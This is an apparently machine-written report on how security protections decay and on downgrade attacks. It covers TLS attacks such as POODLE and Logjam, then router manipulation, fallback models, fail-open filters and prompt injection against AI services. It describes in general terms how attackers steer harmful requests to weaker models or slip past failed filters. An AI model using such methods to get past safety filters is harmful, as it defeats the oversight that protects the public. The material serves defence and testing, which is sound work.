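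Copy protection can be worth having even if it lasts only a few months. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) describes a study of 86 games by William Volckmann, a researcher at the Institute for Private Capital. A game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less than it would have uncracked. The loss was about 5% if the game was cracked after six weeks and close to zero after twelve. Most sales come soon after release, so a publisher needs protection for about three months. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports Volckmann's view that publishers could then remove Denuvo, which many players dislike, at little cost.

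In Volckmann's data, more expensive or better-reviewed games weren't cracked sooner, so the data gave publishers little help in predicting which games would be cracked early. Ablon and Bogart had the same difficulty with software flaws. A developer can estimate how long protection lasts across many products but be unable to predict how long it will last for one of them.

Volckmann asked how much each additional week of protection was worth. An AI developer can borrow that method more safely than his figure of twelve weeks, because the value of a week depends on when people buy a game but mainly on when an open-weight substitute for a dangerous AI capability arrives. The harm also need not be greatest at launch, since people planning a long project may start at any time.

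### What makes protection fail suddenly or slowly

Protection fails suddenly when one discovery works against every copy and takes almost no effort to share. When one skilled group cracks a game, for example, everyone else can download the result. A universal jailbreak posted online also meets both conditions. The discovery may have taken months, but the defender sees no decline during that time and so has no warning of the failure.

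The cost of an attack falls slowly when attackers already know the method and lack only computing power or labour, as with DES and paid CAPTCHA solving. This kind of decay is the easiest to forecast, because a defender can estimate the cost of the attack every year and set a date for replacing the mechanism. SHA-1 weakened in this way between 2005 and 2017, although researchers also improved the attack itself. The cost of automated jailbreak searches could fall similarly as computing gets cheaper.

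Steady drift affects mechanisms that learn from past examples. Ordinary changes in software or language are enough to cause it, even without a breakthrough by an attacker, and opponents who adapt on purpose speed it up. The defender can measure drift only with recent, correctly labelled examples.

Retired mechanisms stay in use when many separate owners have to replace them or when old data still depends on them. Thirteen of the 207 exploits in the RAND records used flaws that Ablon and Bogart call immortal because they were in products that were no longer maintained. In another case, Microsoft repaired a flaw in its own product, but the same code stayed vulnerable in another company's product. Repair speed also varies by product type. According to a later RAND report, minor updates arrived on average every 20 days for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. The next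 section examines the best-documented cases of attackers forcing a system back to a retired option, which come from network protocols.

### How far jailbreaks resemble these cases

Someone looking for a software flaw often studies a copy of the program in private, then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, which took a median of 22 days in the RAND records. A jailbreak doesn't need this second step, because the prompt that reveals the weakness is already the attack. It also takes less specialised knowledge, since the attacker can work in ordinary language. Davies's team needed only hours to break the harder of the two models he compared. The years-long lifetimes of software flaws are therefore a poor guide to how long a model will resist jailbreaks.

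The developer of a hosted model can look for attackers while they are still searching for an attack that works, because every attempt on the model passes through its servers. The designers of DES never had this advantage. The developer's view is incomplete, however, because an attacker can spread attempts over several accounts or practise on an open-weight model first.

Repairing a model differs even more from repairing software. A programmer who fixes a software flaw can usually identify the faulty lines and check that the attack no longer works. Retraining a model changes its behaviour across many inputs, so it may block one wording of a jailbreak but miss another, or make the model worse elsewhere. OpenBSD grew safer because its developers kept most of the code and gradually removed its flaws. Nobody has shown that the number of possible jailbreaks is similarly limited, and each new model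 may introduce new weaknesses. A long history of attacks and repairs is therefore not enough reason to assume that a model has become safer.

Hosted models avoid the slow replacement that kept MD5 and SHA-1 in use, because the developer can change a filter for every user on the same day or withdraw the model. Open-weight models lack this advantage, and their weaknesses can last as long as the immortal flaws in the RAND records. The advantage is also smaller if the developer keeps an older model running, for example as a fallback, without repairing it at the same time as the new one.

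Clark and colleagues' finding about inherited flaws probably applies best to AI models. Developers often build a new model with training data and methods from the last one, so old jailbreaks may still work on it, just as 77% of the first vulnerabilities in new software also affected older versions. If a publicly known attack works on a new model, the model has no honeymoon period before its first flaw is found. Testing a new model against every known jailbreak before release takes little effort, but passing rules out only the attacks that people have already found.

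## How forced fallback broke network protocols, and how it was stopped

An outdated security mechanism can harm even people who have a better one, if an attacker can make their computers use the old one. The best-documented examples come from TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a secure website. Its earliest versions were called SSL, and the full sequence is SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

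### How two computers choose a version

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The browser sends the newest version of TLS it supports, a random number and a list of the encryption methods it accepts. The server replies with the version and method it has chosen, its own random number and a certificate to prove its identity. The two sides then work out a shared secret key. The first messages travel unencrypted, so anyone who controls the network between the browser and the server, such as the operator of a rogue wifi hotspot, can read and change them.

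SSL 2.0 didn't check whether the handshake messages had been altered, so an attacker could delete the strong encryption methods from the browser's list and make the two sides settle on a weak one. SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the handshake. Each side uses the new secret key to compute a code from all the messages it has sent and received, and if someone has altered a message, the codes don't match and the connection ends. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) traces the problem from SSL 2.0 through 15 published attacks.

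However, many servers that supported SSL 3.0 still accepted SSL 2.0, so the new check gave them little protection. An attacker could change the version number in the browser's first message and get an SSL 2.0 handshake, which didn't include the check.

### POODLE

Later versions kept the final check, but browsers undermined it. Some old servers had bugs that made the handshake fail when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise. To keep those sites working, browsers retried failed handshakes with older versions, going down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

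In *This POODLE Bites*, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) showed how an attacker could exploit browsers' retries. The attacker blocks every handshake that offers TLS 1.0 or later, and the browser retries with older versions until it offers SSL 3.0. The check at the end of the handshake doesn't reveal the interference, because it covers only the messages in that handshake and each retry starts a new one. The server can't distinguish the connection from one made by an old browser.

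SSL 3.0 also had a serious design flaw. ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014) explains that the protocol authenticates data before encrypting it, when it should do the reverse, so the filler bytes that complete the last block of a message are unprotected. An attacker who can tamper with the victim's traffic and run a script in their browser can make the browser send many requests, alter each one and work out the encrypted data from the server's reactions. Each byte takes about 256 requests, so a 16-character login cookie, which keeps a user signed in, would take about 4,100. The attacker could then use the account without a password.

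Möller and colleagues found no reasonable way to repair SSL 3.0. Turning it off in either the browser or the server stopped the attack completely, but they acknowledged that some operators still needed the protocol for old equipment.

### FREAK and Logjam

Unlike POODLE, which exploited a protocol version that engineers had once considered secure, FREAK and Logjam (both 2015) exploited encryption that was weak on purpose. American export rules in the 1990s had led software makers to include "export-grade" methods with keys of at most 512 bits. These methods had been officially obsolete since 2000, but *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) reports that about a quarter of web servers still supported them. *no more downgrades*, a conference talk by Bhargavan, lists both attacks as reducing 2,048-bit keys to 512 bits.

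Logjam worked even on browsers that had dropped export-grade encryption. The attacker replaced the browser's list of encryption methods with one that contained only an export-grade method, so the server chose it and sent weak key material. The attacker then changed the method's name in the server's reply to a strong one that the browser had offered. The server signed its key material, but the signature didn't cover the method's name, and many browsers didn't check the material's strength. The attacker could then break the key during the handshake. The final codes that both sides used to check for tampering relied on that key, so the attacker could forge them too.

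FREAK had a similar effect on another way of exchanging keys, but it also needed a programming error that made affected browsers accept a weak key they had never requested. Fixing the browser was enough to stop FREAK, whereas Logjam exploited a flaw in the design of TLS.

A weak option on one server can also expose another. In the DROWN attack, an up-to-date server was vulnerable if it shared its private key with a server that still accepted SSL 2.0, because the attacker could use the other server to decrypt the up-to-date one's traffic. An operator who checked only which versions the up-to-date server accepted would have missed the problem.

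### What counts as a downgrade

Bhargavan and colleagues give a formal definition of downgrade resilience. Each side has a configuration, which sets out the versions and methods it will accept and its order of preference. A function they call Nego takes the two configurations and returns the mode (the combination of version, method and other settings) that the two sides would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade resilient if two honest sides that complete a handshake with each other always get that mode, whatever an attacker on the network does:

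actual mode = Nego(browser's configuration, server's configuration)

Suppose a browser supports TLS 1.2 and 1.3, a server supports 1.0 through 1.3, and both prefer the newest version. Nego returns 1.3. If the connection uses 1.2 instead, someone has downgraded it, even though 1.2 may still be secure. If the server supports nothing newer than 1.2, then 1.2 is the correct result. An old version alone doesn't prove an attack, so an investigator has to know which versions both sides could have used.

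When a protocol meets the definition, weak modes that the two sides would never choose on their own do no harm, so an operator can keep an old method for old equipment without endangering everyone else. This depends on authentication staying sound whichever mode an attacker targets. If both sides accept a mode that is insecure in every respect, no cryptographic technique can stop an attacker from pushing them into it.

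Bhargavan and colleagues concluded that TLS up to version 1.2 wasn't downgrade resilient in general. They proved that SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, does meet the definition when users log in with cryptographic keys, because both sides then sign all the messages that determine the choice.

Alashwali and Rasmussen classify the attacks by what the attacker weakens, which fault makes this possible, what the attacker does to the messages and how much damage results. The e-mail attack in the last row of the table appears later in this section.

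| Attack | What the attacker weakens | What happens to the messages | Fault behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Protocol version | The attacker blocks them | Browsers retry with older versions |
| FREAK | Encryption method | The attacker changes them | Browsers accept a key they didn't request |
| Logjam | Encryption method | The attacker changes them | The signature doesn't cover the method |
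| E-mail stripping | The whole encryption layer | The attacker changes them | Mail servers continue without encryption |

Thirteen of the 15 attacks broke a main guarantee of TLS, such as secrecy, and the other two only moved the connection to a less preferred mode. The count of 13 probably overstates the danger a little, because nine of the 15 attacks had no working implementation and Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly assumed the worst outcome for those.

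### The fallback signal

In April 2015, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs, adopted a remedy for forced retries. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (RFC 7507; Moeller and Langley, 2015) has the browser add a signal to its list of methods whenever it retries with an older version. A server that receives the signal refuses the connection if it supports a newer version than the one offered.

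For example, an attacker blocks a browser's TLS 1.2 handshake, and the browser retries with 1.1 and includes the fallback signal. A server that supports 1.2 refuses the connection, because it and the browser should not have needed 1.1. An old server that doesn't recognise the signal ignores it and connects as before. If the attacker deletes the signal, the check at the end of the new handshake should detect the change.

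The signal works only if both sides support it. It also doesn't stop FREAK or Logjam, which alter the list of methods in the first handshake and don't need a retry. An attacker who can break the key during the handshake, as in Logjam, can delete the signal and then forge the final check.

Moeller and Langley recommend the signal but don't require it. They allow that when a new version has just come out and many connections fail, falling back by one version may be better than not connecting. The browser can then leave out the signal for that step, which leaves the step open to attack. The server also can't tell whether an attacker or a poor network connection caused a retry.

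Updating only some of a website's servers can cause connection failures. A browser may fail to connect to an old server, retry with the signal, reach an updated server and be refused. Moeller and Langley advise operators to update all the software first, with the newest protocol version switched off, and to turn that version on only after removing the old servers that can't handle it.

### Signing the whole negotiation

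TLS 1.3 removes the weakness behind Logjam. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) requires a server that proves its identity with a certificate to sign the entire handshake, including the browser's list and the server's choice. The server signs with its long-term private key, so breaking the key for one connection isn't enough to forge the signature. If an attacker changes the list, the browser finds that the signature doesn't match the messages it sent.

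TLS 1.3 also removes much of the need for retries, which the fallback signal only made safer. The browser now lists the versions it supports in a separate part of its first message, which causes fewer problems for servers that mishandled the old version number.

A signature protects only the handshake messages it covers. In an early draft of TLS 1.3, the record of the handshake restarted if the server asked the browser to try different key settings. Bhargavan and colleagues showed that an attacker could fake such a request and push the two sides to a less preferred setting. The final standard keeps the earlier messages in the record. A signature also depends on a secure hash function. The final check in TLS 1.0 and 1.1 relied on MD5 and SHA-1, so a collision could in theory hide an attacker's changes.

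Proxies limit the protection further. Some security products and company networks place a proxy between the browser and the website, so the browser has one TLS connection to the proxy and the proxy has another to the site. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10–40% of proxied connections offered encryption known to be broken. Even if the browser's connection to the proxy is secure, the user can't see whether the proxy's connection to the site is.

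The largest gap is that the new signature exists only in TLS 1.3. Most browsers and servers kept 1.2 for compatibility, so an attacker could still try to downgrade them to 1.2 and use the old attacks. Attackers had once used SSL 2.0 in much the same way to avoid the check in SSL 3.0.

### A marker in the server's random number

Bhargavan and colleagues worked with the designers of TLS 1.3 on a way to close that gap. In their solution, the server puts its newest supported version into the random number it sends in every handshake, and the browser compares that version with the one the connection is using. In most TLS 1.2 connections, the server already signs the random number along with its key material, so an attacker can't change the number without invalidating the signature.

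Under the published standard, a server that supports TLS 1.3 adds a fixed marker to its random number when it agrees to an older version. The last eight bytes of the number then begin with the letters "DOWNGRD", according to a message on the mailing list of curl (2021), a program for transferring data. A browser that also supports 1.3 should end the connection when it finds the marker, since the two could have used 1.3. An older browser treats the marker as part of an ordinary random number and connects normally.

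Bhargavan and colleagues proved that when both sides have this kind of protection, a browser that supports a range of versions is as safe from downgrades as one that supports only 1.3. The proof applies only when the server signs its random number, so it doesn't cover an older TLS 1.2 key exchange based on RSA encryption, which has no such signature.

Libraries also have to implement the marker correctly. hkario, in *ServerHello.random does not include downgrade sentinel when negotiating TLS 1.1 or earlier*, reported that Mozilla's security library left it out when the connection fell to 1.1 or below, where it mattered most. A Red Hat bug report describes the opposite mistake in another library, GnuTLS, which added the marker even to TLS 1.3 connections. Ordinary use would probably not have revealed Mozilla's error, because connections work without the marker until someone attacks them. A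 Haskell library on Hackage therefore includes a way to force a downgrade and test whether the browser's side detects it.

An earlier check of this kind had created a weakness. Browsers put the number of the newest protocol version they supported inside an encrypted part of the handshake, so that the server could compare it with the one sent unencrypted. Bhargavan and colleagues recount that many servers' responses revealed whether the two matched, and attackers could use this to decrypt secrets.

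### Removing the old versions

In March 2021 the IETF's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996) banned the use of both versions and withdrew the fallback signal. Its abstract argues that removing old versions leaves attackers fewer targets, makes configuration mistakes less likely and simplifies maintenance. TLS 1.2 had been the recommended version since 2008, so users had plenty of time to switch. The 2026 revision of the TLS 1.3 standard also forbids agreeing to use 1.0 or 1.1.

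Removing the old version is the only remedy that works without detecting the attacker. If neither side will use SSL 3.0, an attacker who blocks handshakes can prevent a connection but can't force a weak one. Removal also protects people against undiscovered flaws in the old version. However, equipment that supports nothing newer can no longer connect.

However, servers can keep supporting a protocol version after it is banned. The IETF prohibited SSL 2.0 in 2011, but Bhargavan and colleagues reported in 2016 that about 10% of web servers still supported it. TLS 1.2 also remains in use, so browsers still need the marker.

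### When e-mail falls back to no encryption

Mail servers originally exchanged messages in plain text. Encryption came later as an optional upgrade. The receiving server announces that it supports TLS, and the sending server asks to start it. The announcement and the request travel unencrypted, so anyone on the route can corrupt them.

Many mail servers deliver a message without encryption if the upgrade to an encrypted connection fails. An attacker can therefore prevent encryption by corrupting one command, without breaking any cipher. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a study that found evidence of corrupted commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. Senders would normally have had no sign that anything was wrong.

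The mail operators allowed fallback because some receiving servers don't support encryption, and a sender that insisted on it couldn't deliver mail to them. But a sender that falls back for every server also gives up protection with servers that do support encryption. To avoid this, the sender must know in advance which servers support encryption, from a source the attacker can't alter.

### Three conditions for a downgrade

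Each of these attacks needed three conditions, which also serve as a checklist for other systems:

1. A weaker option remains available, whether in the system itself or in another that shares its keys.
2. An attacker can influence which option the system uses, for example by changing a message or causing a failure.
3. No one reliably checks that the system used the option it should have.

Removing old versions eliminates the first condition. Signatures, the fallback signal and the marker mainly address the third. The second is hard to eliminate on an open network because an attacker who controls the connection can always block messages.

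A hosted language model can easily meet the first two conditions. Developers often keep older models running, sometimes as a fallback for blocked questions. Users can influence which model answers without intercepting traffic, because routers and filters respond to what users write.

The third condition works differently for AI models. In TLS, the browser and the server both want the strong option, so each can help detect interference with the other. But a person who wants to misuse a model is one of the two parties and prefers the weak option. A signature would prove only that the request arrived as the attacker wrote it. Bhargavan and colleagues' definition assumes both parties are honest, so it gives no guarantee here, and the developer alone has to check which option is chosen.

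The correct choice is also harder to define for AI models than for TLS. The client's and server's configurations determine the right TLS mode exactly, but the right model for a request may depend on what the request means, which a router or filter can misjudge. The developer can avoid part of this problem because it controls all the available models. For instance, if every model that could give dangerous biology help has an equally strong biology filter, an attacker gains much less by reaching a different one.

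SSL 3.0 carried the same login cookies as TLS 1.2, so an attacker who broke it got the same reward. An older AI model, by contrast, may be a safe fallback even if its safety training is easy to defeat, provided it lacks the knowledge to help with an attack.

The comparison with TLS is closest when the attacker is a third party, such as someone who plants instructions in a web page that a model reads for an honest user. In that case, the user and the developer both want the stronger protection. If the service reliably reports which model produced an answer, the user's application can reject answers from any model it isn't configured to accept, just as a browser ends the connection when it finds the marker.

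## Finding every route to a weaker model or a missing filter

A downgrade attack can succeed only if the system still offers a weaker option, so a defender has to know which options exist. A single AI product may use several models, settings and filters under one name, and an attacker needs to reach only the weakest of them.

### Making the inventory

A route is the full combination of model, settings and filters that handles a request. An inventory should record six things about each route:

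- the model and its exact version
- the reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers
- whether the service runs the full model or a compressed copy, which stores the parameters less precisely to save computing
- the interface, such as a chat app, a coding tool, an API or a cloud company that resells the model
- the filters that run, and whether they block requests or only record them
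- who or what chooses the route, such as the user, a customer's software, a router or a filter

A system with three models, two reasoning settings, four interfaces and two filter modes has 48 possible routes (3 × 2 × 4 × 2). Many will be unreachable, but the operator should confirm this by trying them, because staff are unlikely to have tested a route they never meant to offer.

The operator can draw up a first list from code and configuration files, then compare it with logs of which model answered each request. Any model that appears in the logs but not on the list points to a missed route. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) identify some likely gaps. Retry buttons, regenerated answers and follow-up calls after a model has used a tool often build their own requests, and each can leave out settings that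 the main path includes. If several AI agents work in one session, every agent's calls need the settings too. The guide covers missing fallback settings, which only cause an unnecessary refusal, but a customer's own filter can be left out in the same way.

A fallback can change the reasoning setting and speed as well as the model. Anthropic's API lets customers choose both settings for the fallback attempt. The same fallback model may therefore reason at length on one route and not at all on another, so each combination of model and settings needs its own entry.

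The logs have to show which model answered as well as which one the user requested. After a conversation with Fable 5 switches to the fallback model, later turns can go straight to that model with no marker in the answer. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the API's usage record, which shows the switch in every case.

For each route, the operator then needs to know whether the model could cause the harm with its safeguards off. If it could, the route needs the same protection as the main one. Testers can check this by sending one fixed set of harmful and harmless requests directly to every route, without letting a router choose. A fixed set won't find new attacks, but it will show where the routes differ. For an invented service, the result might look like this:

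| Route | Who or what chooses it | Filters | Could the model cause the harm? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, chat app | User | Input and output | Yes | Keep |
| Main model, overnight batch service | Customer's software | Input only | Yes | Add the output filter |
| Compressed copy at busy times | Traffic control software | Input and output | Not tested | Test before further use |
| Last year's model | Main model's filter | Older input filter | No | Keep, and retest if it gets new tools |
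| Staff test page | Anyone with the address | None | Yes | Close |

### How a router scores a request

Operators use routers mainly to save money. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) mentions a Microsoft router that chooses between small models and GPT-5 and reportedly cuts costs by up to 60%.

A typical router chooses between an expensive strong model and a cheap weak one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, explain that it estimates the strong model's win rate, which is the chance that the strong model would give the better answer. It then compares the win rate with a threshold, α, that the operator sets:

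use the strong model if P(strong model wins | request) ≥ α; otherwise use the weak model

Suppose a router estimates a 40% chance that the strong model wins, a 20% chance that the weak model wins and a 40% chance of a tie. The win rate is 0.40, so the weak model answers if α is 0.42. Raising α saves money because the weak model then handles more requests.

Many routers learn these scores from people's choices between pairs of answers, so the scores predict the quality of an answer rather than the danger of a request. The right response to a harmful request is a refusal, but people comparing answers may not prefer the strong model's refusal to the weak model's answer. Nothing in the score directs a harmful request to the model more likely to refuse it.

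In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025, presented at the EACL language-processing conference in March 2026), Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested where routers send harmful requests when nobody tries to manipulate them. They gave 50 harmful requests to three openly published routers, which chose between GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. The routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to GPT-4o. When the requests were plainly worded, GPT-4o refused all of them and Mistral answered all of them, so a system that used the first router would have answered about 96%.

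They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon. One sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger of two Llama 3 models. The other sent only 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The published attack success rates cover only GPT-4o and Mistral, so the 10% figure doesn't show that the Claude system was unsafe. All these models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer small models may refuse more often.

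Kassem and colleagues suspect that the routers' training data caused the problem. Of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. But elsewhere they describe the training data for harmful requests as mostly favouring the strong model, so the cause remains unclear. They also found that adding terms from mathematics or programming to requests on other subjects switched an average of 98% of them from the weak model to the strong one.

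### When someone manipulates the router

Zhang and colleagues describe three threats. In cost escalation, an attacker makes the router send simple requests to the expensive model. In quality hijacking, the attacker diverts difficult requests to the weak model, which gives worse answers. These two attacks usually involve tampering with someone else's request, as in the TLS attacks. In a safety bypass, the attacker is the user, who steers a harmful request towards a model less likely to refuse it.

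They tested safety bypasses on four routers with 250 harmful prompts, 200 of which already used a jailbreak. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 76%. They set each router's threshold so that about half the prompts went to each model without interference. Then they added text to the prompts to change the router's scores. The table shows the most successful manipulation of each router.

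| How the router predicts the better model | Harmful answers before manipulation | Prompts sent to the weak model afterwards | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 45.2% | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Learned profiles of models and requests | 42.8% | 96.2% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 72.6% | 58.9% |
| Language model that rates likely quality | 40.4% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

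For most of the routers, ordinary routing did more damage than the manipulation. GPT-4o alone would have given harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, but the systems gave them to more than 40% before anyone interfered. If w is the share of prompts that go to the weak model, the two models' own rates predict the result:

harmful answers = 10.4% + 65.6% × w

The 65.6 points are the difference between the two models. The formula gives 43.2% when w is 0.5 and 73.5% when w is 0.962, where the measured result is 73.4%. The formula is within four percentage points of every result in the table. An operator who raises α to save money increases w just as an attacker does, so a change to a cost setting needs a safety test. Better protection on the weak model reduces the 65.6-point gap, which helps whether an attacker or the operator raises w.

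Zhang and colleagues propose a filter, also called RerouteGuard, that checks requests before they reach the router. It pairs each new request with four ordinary ones and uses a small model to classify whether the two requests in each pair are the same kind. If at least three of the four comparisons suggest manipulation, the filter blocks the request. It caught nearly all the manipulated requests in the tests and took 0.009 seconds per request.

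The alternatives did much worse. A vote among four routers gave almost no protection, because the same added text worked on most of them. Prompt Guard, a published jailbreak filter, stopped most manipulated requests but also flagged nearly all the ordinary ones.

RerouteGuard was weaker against attackers who adapted to it. Those who could see only the scores failed completely, but those with full access to the router and the filter rerouted between 26% and 32% of requests. Zhang and colleagues give the average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The filter wrongly flagged about 4% of difficult but harmless requests.

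These figures are weak evidence that RerouteGuard would stop downgrades. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on cost escalation, in which added text pushes simple requests towards the strong model. A safety bypass instead pushes harmful requests towards the weaker model. The test attacks also came from the same three methods as the training attacks, so a new method might get past RerouteGuard more often.

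An operator who uses such a filter against downgrades could send suspicious requests to the best-protected model instead of blocking them. A false positive would then use extra computing, but the user would still get an answer. An attacker could exploit this to run up the operator's bill, so the operator would also need a spending limit for each account.

Unlike a router, which chooses a model before any model has answered, a cascade saves money by letting the weakest model answer first. A separate component then judges whether that answer is good enough or a stronger model should try. Sun and colleagues found that attacking the weak models and that component together could reduce accuracy, raise costs and make jailbreaks more successful.

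The strong model's safety training has no effect if the cascade stops before reaching that model. The judging component usually rates answers on quality, so it might accept a harmful answer because the answer is fluent and complete. The operator should therefore filter every answer the cascade returns, whichever model wrote it.

There is less evidence about routers in large consumer services. In 2025, SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* reported a claim by Adversa AI, a security company, that users could make GPT-5's router send requests to older, less safe models. Adversa called the weakness PROMISQROUTE. Its researchers had noticed inconsistencies in GPT-5's replies, then found that some old jailbreaks worked again when the prompt included certain wording. They concluded that a different model was answering.

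That explanation is plausible, but the replies alone don't prove it. The same model can answer a request differently by chance, and added wording can weaken its refusal. To tell these explanations apart, testers would need OpenAI's logs or many repeated trials with the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues cite the case as a real attack, but their source is Adversa's own report, so they don't independently confirm it.

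Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, recommended putting a filter before the router, protecting every model equally well, or ideally both. The results on open routers support this advice even if Adversa was wrong about GPT-5.

### Fallback to a less capable model

Anthropic designed Fable 5 so that when its filters flag a request about biology or offensive cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic's own apps switched automatically, but API customers had to turn the fallback on for each request and otherwise got a refusal. Anthropic deliberately made the filters block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the fallback lets users still get answers to them.

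*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found Opus 4.8 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in one set of automated attacks, which succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. The design doesn't depend on Opus 4.8 being harder to jailbreak.

If expected harm is the attack success rate multiplied by how much a successful answer helps the attacker, Opus 4.8 is safer than Fable 5 only if its successful answers are less than 47% as helpful as those from Fable 5 (2.72 ÷ 5.76 ≈ 0.47). The argument for the fallback therefore depends on Opus 4.8 being much less capable in the blocked areas.

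The study covered ten general categories of harm, so its rates may not hold for the biology and cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's filters flag. New attacks could also change either rate. The old model's lack of a capability is a more stable basis for the design than these rates, though a developer can extend an old model's abilities by giving it new tools.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing gives the user whatever help Opus 4.8 can provide. This adds little risk as long as anyone can choose Opus 4.8 directly, because an attacker gains almost nothing by reaching it through Fable 5. But if the filter stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, the user keeps the unfinished text and Opus 4.8 can continue from it. This route needs separate testing, because tests of Opus 4.8 alone don't cover cases where it builds on a more capable model's work.

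For later models, Anthropic chose the fallback separately for each subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives these rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

| Flagged request | Sent to Opus 5 | Sent to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
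| Development of leading language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5's biology safeguards are similar to Opus 4.8's. It can therefore take flagged biology requests from Opus 5.5, but it needs a fallback for cybersecurity. Whoever compiles an inventory should assess each fallback model separately for each kind of harm.

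In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on the less capable model after a switch unless the user changes it back. That model may then receive requests on subjects other than the one that triggered the filter, so testers should continue the conversation after the switch and change the subject. They should also test accounts with special permissions. Anthropic gives some verified organisations access with fewer cybersecurity or biology restrictions, so the same request to the same model may take a different route depending on the account.

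### Telling users which model answered

Fable 5's launch in June 2026 led to a dispute over hidden restrictions. Its system card said that Anthropic would subtly degrade answers to requests that appeared aimed at developing leading language models, without users seeing it. Understanding AI reports that critics feared the policy would prevent academics from testing the model or using it for public-interest research. Others argued that users couldn't trust a model that might get worse without telling them. Lambert called the statement "appalling". The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to send these requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

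Testers can miss a switch between models even when the developer discloses it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

A fallback model can raise a benchmark score substantially. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions with the fallback on, meaning Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, so that the score reflected only what Fable 5 provides by itself, it fell to 56%.

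Safety testers also need to know which model answered each request. When five of 100 harmful requests succeed, the developer may need a stricter filter if Fable 5 answered them, or a less capable fallback if Opus 4.8 did.

Visible switching also lets attackers learn which wording triggers the filter, as visible blocking did for spammers. Anthropic makes this probing more expensive on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by charging for requests that its filters for biology, reasoning extraction and language-model development stop before an answer begins. It doesn't charge for other requests stopped at that stage, including cybersecurity ones. Anthropic says it charges in the categories where false positives are rarest, so honest users should seldom have to pay for a filter's mistake.

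### When a filter can't run

A filter can crash, run out of time or receive a file it can't read. If the system then lets the request through (fails open), honest users can keep working, but an attacker can wait for the filter to fail. Suppose brief faults stop a filter from checking one request in 1,000, at random. An attacker who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one copy through unchecked (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

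Real faults tend to cluster in outages, so an attacker may wait longer for a gap but can then send many requests through it. An attacker who can cause the fault, for example by overloading the filter, doesn't have to wait. Mail servers that deliver messages unencrypted when encryption fails have the same weakness.

At the same fault rate, a service that fails closed and receives a million requests a day would refuse about 1,000 of them because of filter faults, nearly all harmless. An attacker who could crash the filter could also stop the service for everyone. To limit the disruption, an operator can fail closed only on models that could cause serious harm, and send requests for those models to a less capable one until the filter recovers.

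The same choice arises when the fallback model is unavailable. Bricken and colleagues explain that if Fable 5's filter blocks a request and Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the API returns a refusal. It doesn't send the request back to Fable 5, so this step fails closed.

Customers who use a hosted filter depend on the provider's rule for handling incomplete checks. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the answer through a group of classifiers, so a customer needs to know what happens if either check doesn't finish and whether the response will show it. If there is no warning, the filter may have approved the content or never examined it. The customer's software should therefore look for a record that both checks finished, and treat a missing record as a failure.

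Staff can test the rule on a copy of the service by switching the filter off, slowing it down and making it return an unreadable result. They should record what the user receives each time. They should also repeat the test whenever someone changes the software around the filter, since a new time limit or retry rule could make a service that fails closed start to fail open.

A filter can also keep running but stop catching what it used to catch. On a Microsoft support forum, jaehyung1.lee (2026) reported that Microsoft's filter was giving lower severity ratings to content it had previously blocked. The customer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate, become less sensitive or developed a temporary fault, and asked for a record of changes. Sending the same small set of test requests every day would at least show customers when the filter's behaviour changed.

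### Old versions and other providers

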